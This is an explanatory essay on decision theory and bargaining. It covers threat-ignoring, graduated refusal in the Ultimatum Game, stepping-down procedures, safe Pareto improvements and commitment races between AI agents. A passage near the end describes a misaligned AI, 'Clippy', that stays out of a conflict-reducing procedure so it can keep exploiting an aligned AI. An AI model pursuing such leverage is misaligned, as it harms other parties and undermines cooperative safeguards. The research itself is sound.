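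Gauthier objects that the alternative can make rationality a curse, since rational people will predictably do worse than some irrational ones. Parfit accepts that this can happen but does not count it against his view. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

### Refusing without a separate rule

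Some decision theorists avoid the conflict between rule and act by having the agent evaluate policies instead of individual acts. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand. In the numerical example, the policy of refusing had an expected loss of at most 10 and the policy of yielding had an expected loss of 40, so an updateless agent refuses even after the mistake has happened, without needing a special rule against exploitation.

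Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also supports refusal, for related reasons. An agent that uses it treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that others may also be able to work out, and asks which output would have the best results overall, counting the effects on anyone who predicts it. Suppose a threatener works through the agent's procedure before deciding whether to make a threat. The threatener has reason to make the threat only if the procedure's output is to yield, so the agent refuses. It would still take shelter from a storm, because the storm does not depend on anyone's prediction of what the agent will do. This approach avoids some of the difficulties of defining exploitation, but the agent must judge which events depend on such predictions.

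Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agrees with the philosopher Edward McClennen that when both sides choose at once, it is a mistake to choose as if the other side will see your choice and respond to it. In Chicken, a driver who reasons this way will go straight, expecting the other driver to foresee it and swerve, so two drivers who both reason this way will crash.

Gibbard traces the mistake to an ambiguity in the sentence "If I go straight, the other driver expects me to". This may be reasonable as an inference from evidence, since if both drivers are rational and can work out what rationality requires, the other driver expected whatever I end up doing. It does not follow that if I *were* to go straight, the other driver *would have* expected it. Gibbard compares this to someone good at arithmetic who can collect prizes of $58 and $67 only by giving the correct total.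 If she is going to answer $130, that is evidence that the total is $130, but choosing that answer cannot make it so.

A defender of functional decision theory can reply that the stronger statement is sometimes true. If the other party predicts the agent by running an exact copy of the agent's procedure, the copy and the original must give the same answer. The reply is less convincing when the prediction comes from the agent's reputation or a rough guess, because the prediction could then have been the same even if the agent had acted differently.

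The main objection comes from the coconut case, where the bomb's owner made his threat because he had forgotten about the islander's disposition, so refusing could not have prevented it. An updateless islander may refuse anyway, because the policy looked best before anyone knew about the lapse. Critics object that this islander knowingly dies for the sake of benefits in situations the islander knows are not actual. Defenders answer that islanders with this policy do better on average. But Parfit already accepts that it is best to be a threat-ignorer, so the average does not settle whether this refusal is rational.

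The islander might do better with a policy that makes an exception for honest lapses, but the bomb's owner could then pretend to forget. Gauthier similarly argued, in a passage that Parfit quotes, that any exception might reduce the value that the disposition had beforehand.

An updateless agent also needs an earlier standpoint from which to judge policies, and real agents have no obvious one. In the disastrous version of the numerical example, refusing is the better policy only if the chance of a mistaken demand is below 4%. An agent that starts from an estimate of 1% will refuse, and one that starts from 10% will yield. The theory does not by itself determine which estimate to start from. How two updateless agents should deal with each other is a further problem.

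### Bentham and the mugger

A moral agent who cares only about consequences for everyone can also be easy to exploit. *Bentham's Mugging* (Gustafsson 2022) presents this problem as a dialogue between a mugger and the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The mugger promises to cut off his own finger unless Bentham gives him ten pounds, and explains that he is a deontologist who keeps his word. The finger is worth more than the money, so Bentham's theory favours paying. Bentham worries that paying will encourage copycats, but he pays after the mugger promises to keep it secret and raises the stake to two fingers.

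A selfish person would keep the money, since the mugger threatens to harm only himself. But Bentham, like Kokotajlo's consequentialists, ignores how the mugger set up the options Bentham faces.

Bentham then tries several revisions of his theory. He becomes a rule utilitarian and follows the rules that would have the best results if everybody obeyed them. The mugger asks for ten pounds to take a course that would turn him into an altruist. The best combination is for Bentham to pay and the mugger to take the course, so Bentham's new theory requires him to pay even though the mugger would keep the money. In a later version, Bentham stops counting harms that the victims can still avoid themselves. The mugger then makes a binding arrangement with a thug, who will cut off the mugger's finger unless Bentham pays. The mugger can no longer avoid the harm, so it counts again.

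Finally, Gustafsson's Bentham keeps act utilitarianism but rules out any act that would make him vulnerable to blatant muggings, threats or blackmail. This is much like Kokotajlo's filter, and it works, but Bentham cannot define a mugging and can only say that he knows one when he sees it. The mugger complains that the new theory is ad hoc and does not explain why Bentham should refuse. Bentham replies that it saves him money, and he interrupts when the mugger starts to say what he will do to three of his own fingers. The dialogue shows how an opponent can exploit each new theory once he knows what it is, though it does not prove that every more principled repair would fail.

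### Keeping the rule and convincing others

The dispute matters because an agent's view of rationality can affect whether it keeps the rule under pressure. An agent that shares Parfit's view will judge, when refusal will be disastrous, that it ought to yield and, if it can, get rid of the rule. The rule will therefore last only if something stops the agent from acting on that judgement. For a human this might be a drug or perhaps anger, and for an AI system it might be code that it cannot edit. An agent that shares Gauthier's earlier view may be able to decide to refuse without any such barrier. Parfit allows that it might be easier to acquire a disposition if we believed that acting on it was rational.

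Gauthier's 1994 view would support a rule that holds under moderate pressure but not under extreme pressure. In the numerical example, an opponent could make the agent abandon the rule by threatening a loss of more than 40 units. An agent that foresees this cannot sincerely adopt the rule that the original proposal requires, which is to refuse however bad the consequences.

Other parties must also believe that the agent will refuse. As Parfit notes, it would be best to seem like a threat-ignorer while remaining free to yield, but this works only for an agent that can deceive others. How strongly a threatener must expect refusal to be deterred depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose that it gains *G* if the agent yields, loses *C* by carrying out the threat if the agent refuses, and assigns probability *r* to refusal. Making the threat has an expected value of (1 − *r*)*G* − *rC*,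 which is negative when *r* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If a coconut is worth 1 to the bomb's owner and his life is worth 1,000, even a 0.1% chance of refusal should deter him. But an opponent that could gain 9 and lose only 1 must be more than 90% sure of refusal to be deterred. In either case, deterrence requires the opponent to consider the chance of refusal before making the threat, which the bomb's owner failed to do.

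## How does refusing unfair demands protect an agent, and what does it cost?

An agent doesn't have to refuse every time to deter an opponent that weighs the odds. In the coconut example, even a 0.1% chance of refusal should deter the bomb's owner, so an islander who refused that rarely would be about as well protected as one who never gave in, and far less likely to die if the owner made a threat by mistake. Graduated refusal applies this idea to bargaining. The agent accepts every fair demand, but accepts an unfair one only with a probability low enough that the demander expects to gain nothing over making a fair demand. An agent that does this and also makes a fair demand itself follows what DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy.

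### How often to refuse

The usual setting is the Ultimatum Game, which two people, A and B, play once. A proposes a division of 10 units, and B either accepts it or refuses, in which case both get nothing. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) compares this to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, any price in between benefits both. A buyer who insists on paying $5,300 is in effect offering the seller 1 unit out of 10.

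The obvious simple rules for B have serious drawbacks. If B accepts anything above zero, as standard game theory recommends, A will leave it 1 unit. If B refuses anything below 5 and A offers 4.99, sincerely believing that to be B's fair share, both get nothing because of a hundredth of a unit.

Yudkowsky's solution is for B to refuse with a probability that depends on the demand. Let *d* be the number of units that A demands for itself, and *p* the probability that B accepts. A then expects *p* × *d* units. B considers 5 fair, so whenever *d* is above 5 it wants *p* × *d* to stay below 5:

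> *p* < 5/*d*

B picks a probability just under this limit, because a much lower one would destroy more deals than necessary. The table gives the results without the small reduction that keeps A just below 5.

| A demands | B accepts with probability | A expects | B expects | B gets if it always accepts | B gets if it never accepts an unfair demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
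| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0 |

An adaptive opponent observes B's policy and chooses its best response. B always accepts demands up to 5, so A gains by raising its demand to 5. Any higher demand would give A an expected payoff slightly below 5, so A demands 5. B then gets 5 and never has to refuse a demand.

Always accepting gives B more in the rows for 6 and 8 because those rows hold A's demand fixed. An adaptive A that knew B would always accept would demand 9, leaving B with 1. Against this kind of opponent, graduated refusal gives B 4 units more than always accepting, and it does as well as a strict rule against unfair demands. Graduated refusal does better than the strict rule when A demands 6 anyway, perhaps because A has miscalculated or has a different idea of fairness. B then expects 3.33 units, compared with nothing under the strict rule.

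*Probabilistic Negotiation*, which restates a passage from Yudkowsky's fiction, emphasises that the refusals are not retaliation. An unfair demand may be an honest mistake, so B has no reason to destroy everything that A hoped to gain. B only has to keep A from expecting to do better by asking for more. B should also set its probability of accepting slightly further below the limit for larger demands, so that A does worse on average by demanding 7 than by demanding 6.

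This rule is milder than the original proposal, which was to refuse exploitation whatever the consequences. When A demands 6, B accepts about five times in six. A gains an extra unit each time B accepts, but the chance of refusal cancels out that gain in expectation. A test for exploitation that screened each acceptance separately would block these acceptances, so an agent that uses graduated refusal has to apply the test to its policy as a whole.

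The same method works when refusal leaves the demander with something other than zero. Let *F* be what the demander would get from a fair deal, *D* what it gets if the agent yields, and *N* what it gets if the agent refuses. The agent should yield with a probability just under

> (*F* − *N*) / (*D* − *N*)

In the earlier game of Chicken, *D* is 1 and *N* is −10. If the fair outcome is for both drivers to swerve, *F* is 0 and the limit is 10/11. A driver who swerves ten times out of eleven against an opponent who always goes straight expects about −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for never swerving.

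### What B has to know, and what A has to believe

The derivation doesn't require the fair share to be 5. If B decided that A deserved only 1 unit, and accepted larger demands with a probability just under 1/*d*, an adaptive A would ask for 1 and B would get 9. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder with this power should settle for half, and suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Unlike the 1/*d* rule, this rule backfires. A's best response is to offer B two thirds of the total, which B then refuses more than half the time, so B expects only about 3 units.

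Yudkowsky defends an even split by arguing that proposers can use graduated refusal too. If B refuses everything below 9, A can offer 9 with a probability below 5/9 and otherwise offer less. In his example, A offers 9 half the time and 1 otherwise, and B refuses the 1, so B expects only 4.5. An agent therefore gains nothing by claiming more than others consider fair, if they all respond this way. This makes a shared idea of fairness something like a Schelling point. The argument does not explain where that idea comes from, and according to *Ultimatum Game*, nobody had formally derived the policy from any plausible decision theory.

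B also has to know how much A stands to gain. If a demand looks worth 6 to A but is really worth 8, and B accepts it with a probability of 83%, A expects about 6.7 and gains by making the demand. Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that A's other opportunities cause a similar problem. If A can take its demand for 6 to a second, identical partner when B refuses, it will fail only once in 36 attempts. It then expects 5.83, even though each partner has set the probability correctly for a single meeting. B has to refuse more often, or make sure that a refusal makes A lose something it cannot recover elsewhere.

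A may also be unable to tell whether it is dealing with an agent that refuses. *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a population with some "doves", who accept low offers more readily than other agents. If most agents accept a demand for 7 with 70% probability, A expects 4.9 from them. If doves accept it with 90% probability, A expects 6.3 from a dove. Once more than one agent in 14 is a dove, A expects more than 5 from demanding 7 from a stranger.

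The other agents can compensate by refusing more often. If a fifth of the population are doves, they have to cut their acceptance rate for this demand to just under 67%. But if four fifths are doves, A expects 5.04 from the doves alone, so the others cannot deter A even by refusing every time. An agent's policy therefore protects it less when opponents mistake it for a more compliant agent. This might be one reason human responders refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's policy requires.

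It is also difficult to prove that the refusals will really happen. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% for the highest, 90% for average, 70% for below average, and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The employee received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered a way to make it verifiable, but the company thought this unnecessary.

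A company that knows its employee may trust the result of a private die roll, but a hostile bargainer has less reason to. Suppose A demands 6 and B's die tells it to refuse. B can still get 4 units by accepting, and will get nothing by refusing, so it is tempted to roll again. If A expects B to do so, the announced probabilities will not deter A. With graduated refusal, B has to follow through on a refusal less often than an agent with a strict rule, but it needs just as much resolve when it does.

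### When both sides are sincere

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions show what parties lose through graduated refusal when neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose A and B can run a joint project under one of three plans. The first is worth 0 to A and 10 to B, the second 6 to A and 8 to B, and the third 10 to A and 0 to B. They can also draw lots between two plans, which gives each party a weighted average of the payoffs. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

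The plans lie on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes in which neither party can do better unless the other does worse. Lotteries between the first and second plans, and between the second and third, also lie on it. On a graph with A's payoff on the horizontal axis, the boundary runs in straight lines from (0, 10) to (6, 8) and then to (10, 0).

The Nash solution is (6, 8), because the product of the two gains is 48 there and moving along the boundary in either direction reduces it.

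Each party could gain at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts. They can achieve this by drawing lots between the second and third plans, with a one-in-six chance of the third. A then expects 6 + 4/6 and B expects 8 − 8/6, or about 6.67 each.

There are reasonable arguments for both solutions. Nash's stays the same if the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky's ensures that a party never ends up with less because the available deals have improved in its favour. But A gets more from Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, and B gets more from Nash's. If A insists on 6.67 and B on 8, no agreement satisfies both, and each gets 0.

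Suppose that A uses graduated refusal when B proposes the Nash solution. A thinks B should get 6.67 but B demands 8, so A accepts with a probability just under 6.67/8, or five sixths. A's expected payoff is about 5 and B's is about 6.67. If A makes the proposal, B thinks A should get 6 but A demands 6.67, so B accepts with a probability just under 90%. Each then has an expected payoff of about 6.

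This is much better than getting nothing, but an honest disagreement over a modest difference still leads to a one-in-six or one-in-ten chance of complete failure. If failure means war between two AGIs, even the lower figure is alarming. Each party also expects more from proposing than from responding (6 rather than 5 for A, 6.67 rather than 6 for B), so two agents that both use graduated refusal can still have a reason to hurry to propose first.

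The losses grow quickly as the parties' ideas of fairness diverge. If each party thinks it deserves 6 of 10 units, a demand for 6 succeeds two thirds of the time, so the demander expects 4 units and the responder 2.67. If each thinks it deserves 9, a demand for 9 succeeds one time in nine, so the demander expects 1 unit and the responder about 0.11.

Some loss may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky suggested the policy in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always reach the Pareto boundary without giving some agents a reason to lie about what they want. Lying about what one considers fair raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky wanted to stay as close to the boundary as possible without rewarding such lies.

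### Stepping down to a worse deal

Refusing by lottery produces either the disputed deal or no deal, whereas Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal uses outcomes in between. He considers four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In his example, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks the first player should get 11 and the second 13.

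If the first player agrees to (11, 13), other players will learn that they can gain by claiming an unusual idea of fairness. But the first player can safely agree to (10, 11). The second player then gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have received by accepting an even split, so it gains nothing by claiming more. Both players still do better than the 8 they would get by defecting. Yudkowsky's rule is that negotiators should accept a bargain they consider unfair only if it leaves both sides worse off than the one they consider fair.

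An agent can apply the rule by preparing a list of acceptable outcomes. It starts with the deal it considers fair, then adds deals that are worse for both parties and increasingly unfair to itself. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the agent's own payoff first. At each step, the agent loses 2 and the other party loses 1. The other party prepares a list from its own idea of fairness, and they settle where the lists meet. If their ideas of fairness are too far apart for the lists to meet, they get the outcome without agreement.

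In the joint project, A's list would start at (6.67, 6.67) and continue through (5.67, 6.17) and (4.67, 5.67). B's would start at (6, 8) and continue through (5.5, 7) and (5, 6). If A and B fill in the gaps with smaller steps of the same proportions, the lists meet at about (4.89, 5.78).

B might try to get more by claiming that A's fair share is only 5 and its own is 8.33. The lists would then meet at (3.33, 5), so B would get less than before. On A's list, outcomes that are worse for A are also worse for B, so B cannot push A down the list without getting less itself. For the same reason, A cannot gain by exaggerating its own claim.

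B could, however, gain in this case by adopting A's idea of fairness, because they would then agree on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B would get 6.67. Yudkowsky argues against such flexibility because an agent that accepts whatever standard its opponent proposes will eventually meet somebody who claims that 9 units out of 10 is fair. B accepts a loss in an honest dispute because it cannot reliably tell such disputes from attempts to exploit it, or because giving in would reveal a weakness to others.

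The size of the loss depends on how the lists slope. The next table compares the possible results, including one in which each agent gives up 10 units for every unit it takes from the other.

| How A and B settle the dispute | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each insists on its own solution | 0 | 0 |
| B proposes the Nash solution and A uses graduated refusal | 5 | 6.67 |
| A proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B uses graduated refusal | 6 | 6 |
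| Both step down, giving up 2 to take 1 from the other | 4.89 | 5.78 |
| Both step down, giving up 10 to take 1 from the other | 5.86 | 6.59 |

As the penalty on the other party shrinks towards zero, the result approaches (6, 6.67). Armstrong proposed this outcome directly in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. A would get the 6 that B considers A's fair share, and B would get the 6.67 that A considers B's fair share. Both do at least as well as under any of the methods in the table.

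Armstrong's version is vulnerable because neither party's claim affects its own payoff. B gets 6.67 whether it says that A deserves 6 or 5, so it can reduce A's share without lowering its own payoff. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that put their own payoff first but choose the worst result for the other party whenever their own payoff is the same. Armstrong's rule gives a pirate no reason to be fair, whereas even a tiny penalty does. Armstrong acknowledged that his approach left room for blackmail if the parties could negotiate over their ideas of fairness. Another commenter argued that the penalty could shrink as agents became better able to verify each other's decision procedures.

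*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) develops the idea mathematically. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, it must have some response that keeps the outcome within this set, and its acceptable responses must vary continuously with the others' behaviour. Under these conditions the agents' sets always overlap, and the procedure chooses an outcome in the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for every agent.

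In one example, two players would each get 1 by cooperating, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall 0.1 below 0.8. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each about 0.77, nearly a quarter less than they would get by cooperating, because both feel entitled to more. The theorem guarantees that some outcome is acceptable to both, but that outcome may be poor. For example, if each player accepts only outcomes in which it defects, the only outcome both accept is mutual defection.

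In the Ultimatum Game too, stepping down can leave B with more than refusing by lottery. When A demands 6, B could agree to take 4 on condition that A destroys slightly more than 1 of its 6 units. A ends up with just under 5, the same as its expected payoff under graduated refusal, while B gets 4 instead of an expected 3.33. However, this requires A's cooperation, whereas B can carry out a lottery alone.

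### Why Clippy might opt out

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) observes that Yudkowsky showed how the stepping-down procedure guarantees everyone a minimum payoff if all use it, but did not prove that each agent would choose to use it. DiGiovanni explains why an agent might choose not to.

His example involves an aligned AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight, and it doesn't much mind conflict. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict can no longer happen and will have less reason to limit its demands. Clippy therefore opts out before Friendly has made any commitment.

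In an invented example, Clippy demands 8 of 10 units, and Friendly has a 90% chance of yielding because it fears a fight that would leave both with nothing. Clippy expects 7.2 units if it opts out of the procedure. If it takes part, Friendly can safely insist on an even split, and stepping down from the two claims might give Clippy 4 and Friendly 1. At these payoffs, Clippy prefers to opt out, despite the risk of a fight, as long as it thinks Friendly will yield more than half the time. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy should be less confident that Friendly will yield, but notes that this needs a separate argument.

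Friendly could repair this by committing to demand no more when Clippy takes part than it would have demanded otherwise. Friendly then still yields 90% of the time, and the procedure replaces the fight in the remaining 10%. Clippy expects 7.6 instead of 7.2, and Friendly expects 1.9 instead of 1.8. Both gain, so Clippy has no reason to stay out. But the repair works by preserving Clippy's advantage. It makes the fight less damaging but leaves the usual division as lopsided as before, so it does not serve the purpose of a rule against exploitation.

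Friendly also has to convince Clippy that it will keep this promise. Clippy can observe what Friendly demands, but it needs to know what Friendly would have demanded if Friendly had believed Clippy was staying out. DiGiovanni expects this to be harder to verify than many other commitments, because new information may influence Friendly between the promise and the demand. The repair also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision to take part.

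DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) calls the property that Friendly needs "participation independence", meaning that an agent makes the same demands as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part. Even this may be too weak. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. It demands more because it expects conflict to be less harmful, and this makes it more likely to clash with a counterpart that does stay out.

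*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when agents would adopt arrangements of this general kind, which leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been without them, however they would have bargained. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, the main result holds when the agents commit independently, everyone can trust that the commitments are genuine, and no agent expects the others to bargain harder because it has joined. In DiGiovanni's example, Clippy opts out because it expects Friendly to bargain harder if it joins.

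## What happens when the other side has already bound itself?

Graduated refusal deters an opponent that is still deciding how much to demand, but not one that is already bound, because a bound opponent's demand no longer depends on what the agent will accept. If A is bound to demand 8 of the 10 units, B's rule against giving in ensures that there is no deal rather than lowering A's demand to 5. In the comments under *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni debated how serious this is, after Kokotajlo sketched his agent with a classifier for exploitation.

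### The same argument for the other side

B's rule against accepting less than 5 is supposed to protect it because A sees that demanding 8 would get it nothing, and so asks for 5. DiGiovanni objects that this assumes A chooses its best response to B's rule, when A may have a strong incentive not to. If A adjusts its demands to avoid conflict, it loses bargaining power, because stubborn opponents can push it into accepting less. B adopted its own rule for this reason. A can therefore adopt a pseudo-deontological constraint too, this time against being fair, and insist on 8 units whatever happens. It may also refuse to revise its beliefs about how opponents behave, in case the revision weakens its position.

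DiGiovanni concludes that B's rule and A's rule depend on similar assumptions. Each helps the side that follows it if the other side gives way, but not if the other side is just as firm. The argument for fixing a demand is that an agent open to pressure will end up with less, which is no more a reason to demand 5 than to demand 8. A commenter in a separate discussion of blackmail similarly argued that if an abstract argument shows that victims can protect themselves by committing first, the same argument with the roles swapped shows that blackmailers can defeat them by committing first.

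Kokotajlo replied that, at least as a defence against exploitation, the rule requires no assumptions about opponents. An opponent that hurts the agent without gaining from it may make the agent very unhappy, but has not exploited it.

He then conceded much of the practical point. A consequentialist will adopt the rule only if it expects to meet few opponents who would hurt it for refusing. The logic of commitment races doesn't guarantee that such opponents will be few, because some may already have bound themselves to do harm unless the agent surrenders. If there are enough of them, and they are nasty enough, every strategy that resists exploitation might do a consequentialist more harm than good. Other agents may have further reasons to refuse, and even a consequentialist may value justice or fairness for its own sake.

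DiGiovanni agreed, and apologised for having misunderstood. He considered it almost trivially true that bullies cannot exploit an agent that never concedes to them. But he objected that the constraint might not work "robustly", meaning it might not serve the agent well across the range of opponents it could meet, including those who will not adapt. He also denied that an opponent must be stupid to carry out a threat that brings it no benefit, since it may be following through on a commitment that looked worthwhile when it was made.

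Both expect such commitments to be fairly uncommon, but neither thinks this removes the problem. Kokotajlo also accepts that the two kinds of commitment create the same pressure to hurry. Whether an agent wants to exploit others or protect itself, it gains by deciding early in its own subjective time.

### How many bound opponents can the rule survive?

An invented example shows how the answer depends on the population of opponents. An agent repeatedly meets strangers and divides 10 units with each. Each side demands either 5 or 8 units and loses *k* in a conflict. All opponents can see the agent's disposition, but only the adaptive ones, a share *r*, respond to it. A share *f* have bound themselves to an even split, and a share *h* to taking 8. The agent can be flexible and take whatever it can get, or it can bind itself in either of those two ways.

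| The agent's disposition | Against an adaptive opponent | Against one bound to an even split | Against one bound to take 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Fair (bound to an even split) | 5 | 5 | −*k* |
| Exploitative (bound to take 8) | 8 | −*k* | −*k* |

The average payoffs are:

> flexible: 2*r* + 5*f* + 2*h*
>
> fair: 5*r* + 5*f* − *kh*
>
> exploitative: 8*r* − *k*(*f* + *h*)

Compared with being flexible, being fair gains 3 units from each adaptive opponent and loses *k* + 2 to each opponent bound to take 8. It is therefore the better choice when

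> *h* < 3*r* / (*k* + 2)

Compared with being exploitative, being fair loses 3 units to each adaptive opponent and gains *k* + 5 from each opponent bound to an even split. It is better when

> *f* > 3*r* / (*k* + 5)

The share *h* does not affect this comparison because fair and exploitative agents both end up in conflict with opponents bound to take 8. If *k* is 10, the two conditions are *h* < *r*/4 and *f* > *r*/5. The next table applies these conditions to three populations.

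| Adaptive (*r*) | Bound to an even split (*f*) | Bound to take 8 (*h*) | Flexible agent gets | Fair agent gets | Exploitative agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | **3.5** | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.15 | 2.75 | **4.4** |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **2.9** | 0.5 | −2.8 |

Nobody exploits the fair agent in any of these populations, but it does best only in the first. In the population with 80% adaptive opponents, an agent gains from the rule against giving in but would gain more by exploiting others. Kokotajlo makes the same point without numbers, arguing that an agent confident of meeting consequentialists has a very strong incentive to adopt exploitative policies. In the population where 30% are bound to take 8, the fair agent would do much better by giving in. It might keep its rule if it minded being exploited in itself, apart from the units it loses. A flexible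 agent gives in to 70% of these opponents, so the rule would be the better choice for an agent that minded each surrender as much as losing 3.5 units.

When conflict does more damage, fairness becomes more attractive compared with exploitation but less attractive compared with giving in. The rule is therefore harder to justify to a consequentialist when the stakes are higher. If *k* is 100, a fair agent does better than an exploitative one as long as *f* is more than about 3% of *r*, but it does better than a flexible one only if *h* is less than about 3% of *r*. In the first population, the fair agent would lose 5.5 units on average, while a flexible agent would still get 2.6.

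The example also shows how a capable agent could end up bound to take 8. Suppose every agent believes it lives in the second population and binds itself to take 8 because that disposition does best there. Each agent then meets only opponents who have done the same, and loses 10 in every encounter. Each calculated correctly from its beliefs, and would have done well if the others had not reasoned the same way.

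The fair agent also needs opponents to learn of its rule before they commit. If an adaptive opponent mistakes it for a flexible agent and binds itself to take 8, the fair agent faces another bound opponent. When *k* is 10, the fair agent does better than a flexible one only if more than 80% of adaptive opponents learn of the rule in time.

With graduated refusal and *k* at 10, the agent can accept a demand for 8 almost five times in six without making the demand profitable. Against a bound opponent it then breaks even on average, whereas with strict refusal it would lose 10. In the third population it gets about 3.5, more than a flexible agent gets. This substantially answers the objection from the refuser's side.

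But if the opponents who were bound to an even split also switch to graduated refusal, exploitation becomes much safer. An agent that demands 8 then gets almost 5 on average from them, instead of −10. In the first population, an exploitative agent would get about 5.6, compared with 4.5 for an agent using graduated refusal. The policy keeps an exploiter from gaining at the refuser's expense but hardly punishes it, so the exploiter loses little by meeting refusers while it looks for opponents who give in. Refusers could make exploitation unprofitable again by refusing more often, but they would then lose more whenever they met a bound opponent.

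### Punishing an agent's standard of fairness

Yudkowsky has been more dismissive of commitment races. He said they happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet somebody who seems committed. He answers an unfair demand with graduated refusal, which the other party cannot get around by committing first. He expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover every case.

Bound opponents may also be too foolish to matter. *The Commitment Races problem* considers the objection that an AGI that falls for "commit now before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so could not hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that the unyielding agents in thought experiments are often so simple that they resemble rocks. Such an agent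 would have no power in acausal trade unless more intelligent beings had created it, in which case others would bargain with those beings. But the post also accepts that any participant who isn't suicidal knows the advantage of committing before reading others' commitments. An intelligent agent can therefore choose to be as unyielding as a simple one.

Martín Soto, who has written about the limits of updatelessness, objected that the appeal of Yudkowsky's policy rests on the assumption that the other player will probably best-respond to it. But the other player could try to make Yudkowsky best-respond instead, by checking which standard of fairness he uses and punishing him more the further it is from the other player's own. If he responded to these incentives, he would adopt the other player's standard.

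Suppose A wants B to accept 2 of the 10 units as its fair share, and that conflict leaves both with nothing. If B thinks it deserves a larger amount *s*, A agrees to B's terms with a probability just under 2/*s*. If B thinks it deserves 5, for instance, A agrees less than 40% of the time, so B expects slightly less than 2. B would do at least as well by thinking it deserved 2, and A would then get 8. A's policy uses the formula for graduated refusal, but with an exploitative standard in place of a fair one. If B keeps its standard of 5 and A keeps its policy, both expect about 2.

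Soto concludes that the arguments conflict. An agent has reason to shape others' incentives if it expects them to respond to its policy, but it has reason to respond to them if it expects that they have already shaped its own incentives. Which argument is stronger depends on the agent's early beliefs about its opponents, and two superintelligences might start with different beliefs.

Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would not play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher level wins 9 dollars out of 10. He expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives opponents no reason to try to outdo them in sophistication. Such agents would also see no advantage in outdoing an opponent if both sides were smart enough to understand this. If an opponent insisted on playing anyway, Yudkowsky would refuse every offer below 9 dollars, whatever level the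 opponent chose.

Soto did not dispute that an agent could behave like this, or that most superintelligences conceivably might, but he asked why it was likely. The idea that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, applied to bargaining policies instead of divisions of money, and agents may disagree about it just as they disagree about the money. Soto compared Yudkowsky's smart agent with a young superintelligence that believes most others are simulating it and best-responding to what they find, and so has reason to be stubborn. He also pointed out that the refuser loses too, giving up the dollar on offer and perhaps the chance to get several other players to give way.

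Yudkowsky's answer shows that an agent can make itself immune to escalation. That alone doesn't prevent conflict, because an opponent committed to taking 9 dollars can be equally indifferent to what happens to him.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, wrote that he had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve. He said he had described properties he thought a solution would need, and did not claim to be able to derive one from first principles.

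### Will nearly everyone choose the Fair Policy?

DiGiovanni argues that the Fair Policy solves bargaining only if virtually all agents capable of entering high-stakes bargaining will adopt it, or if those who don't will best-respond to it. He finds both assumptions implausible, even though he grants for the sake of argument that fair-minded agents would agree on what is fair and doesn't require a solution to work in every case.

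If agents commit before they can communicate, they cannot agree to use the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni thinks they would have to reach it separately, through the same decision procedure, with each agent reasoning that its own choice settles what the others choose. Yudkowsky's approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests how this might happen. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents with full knowledge of each other would have to defect. He recommends the same doubt about the claim that whoever commits first in the Ultimatum Game must get 9 dollars.

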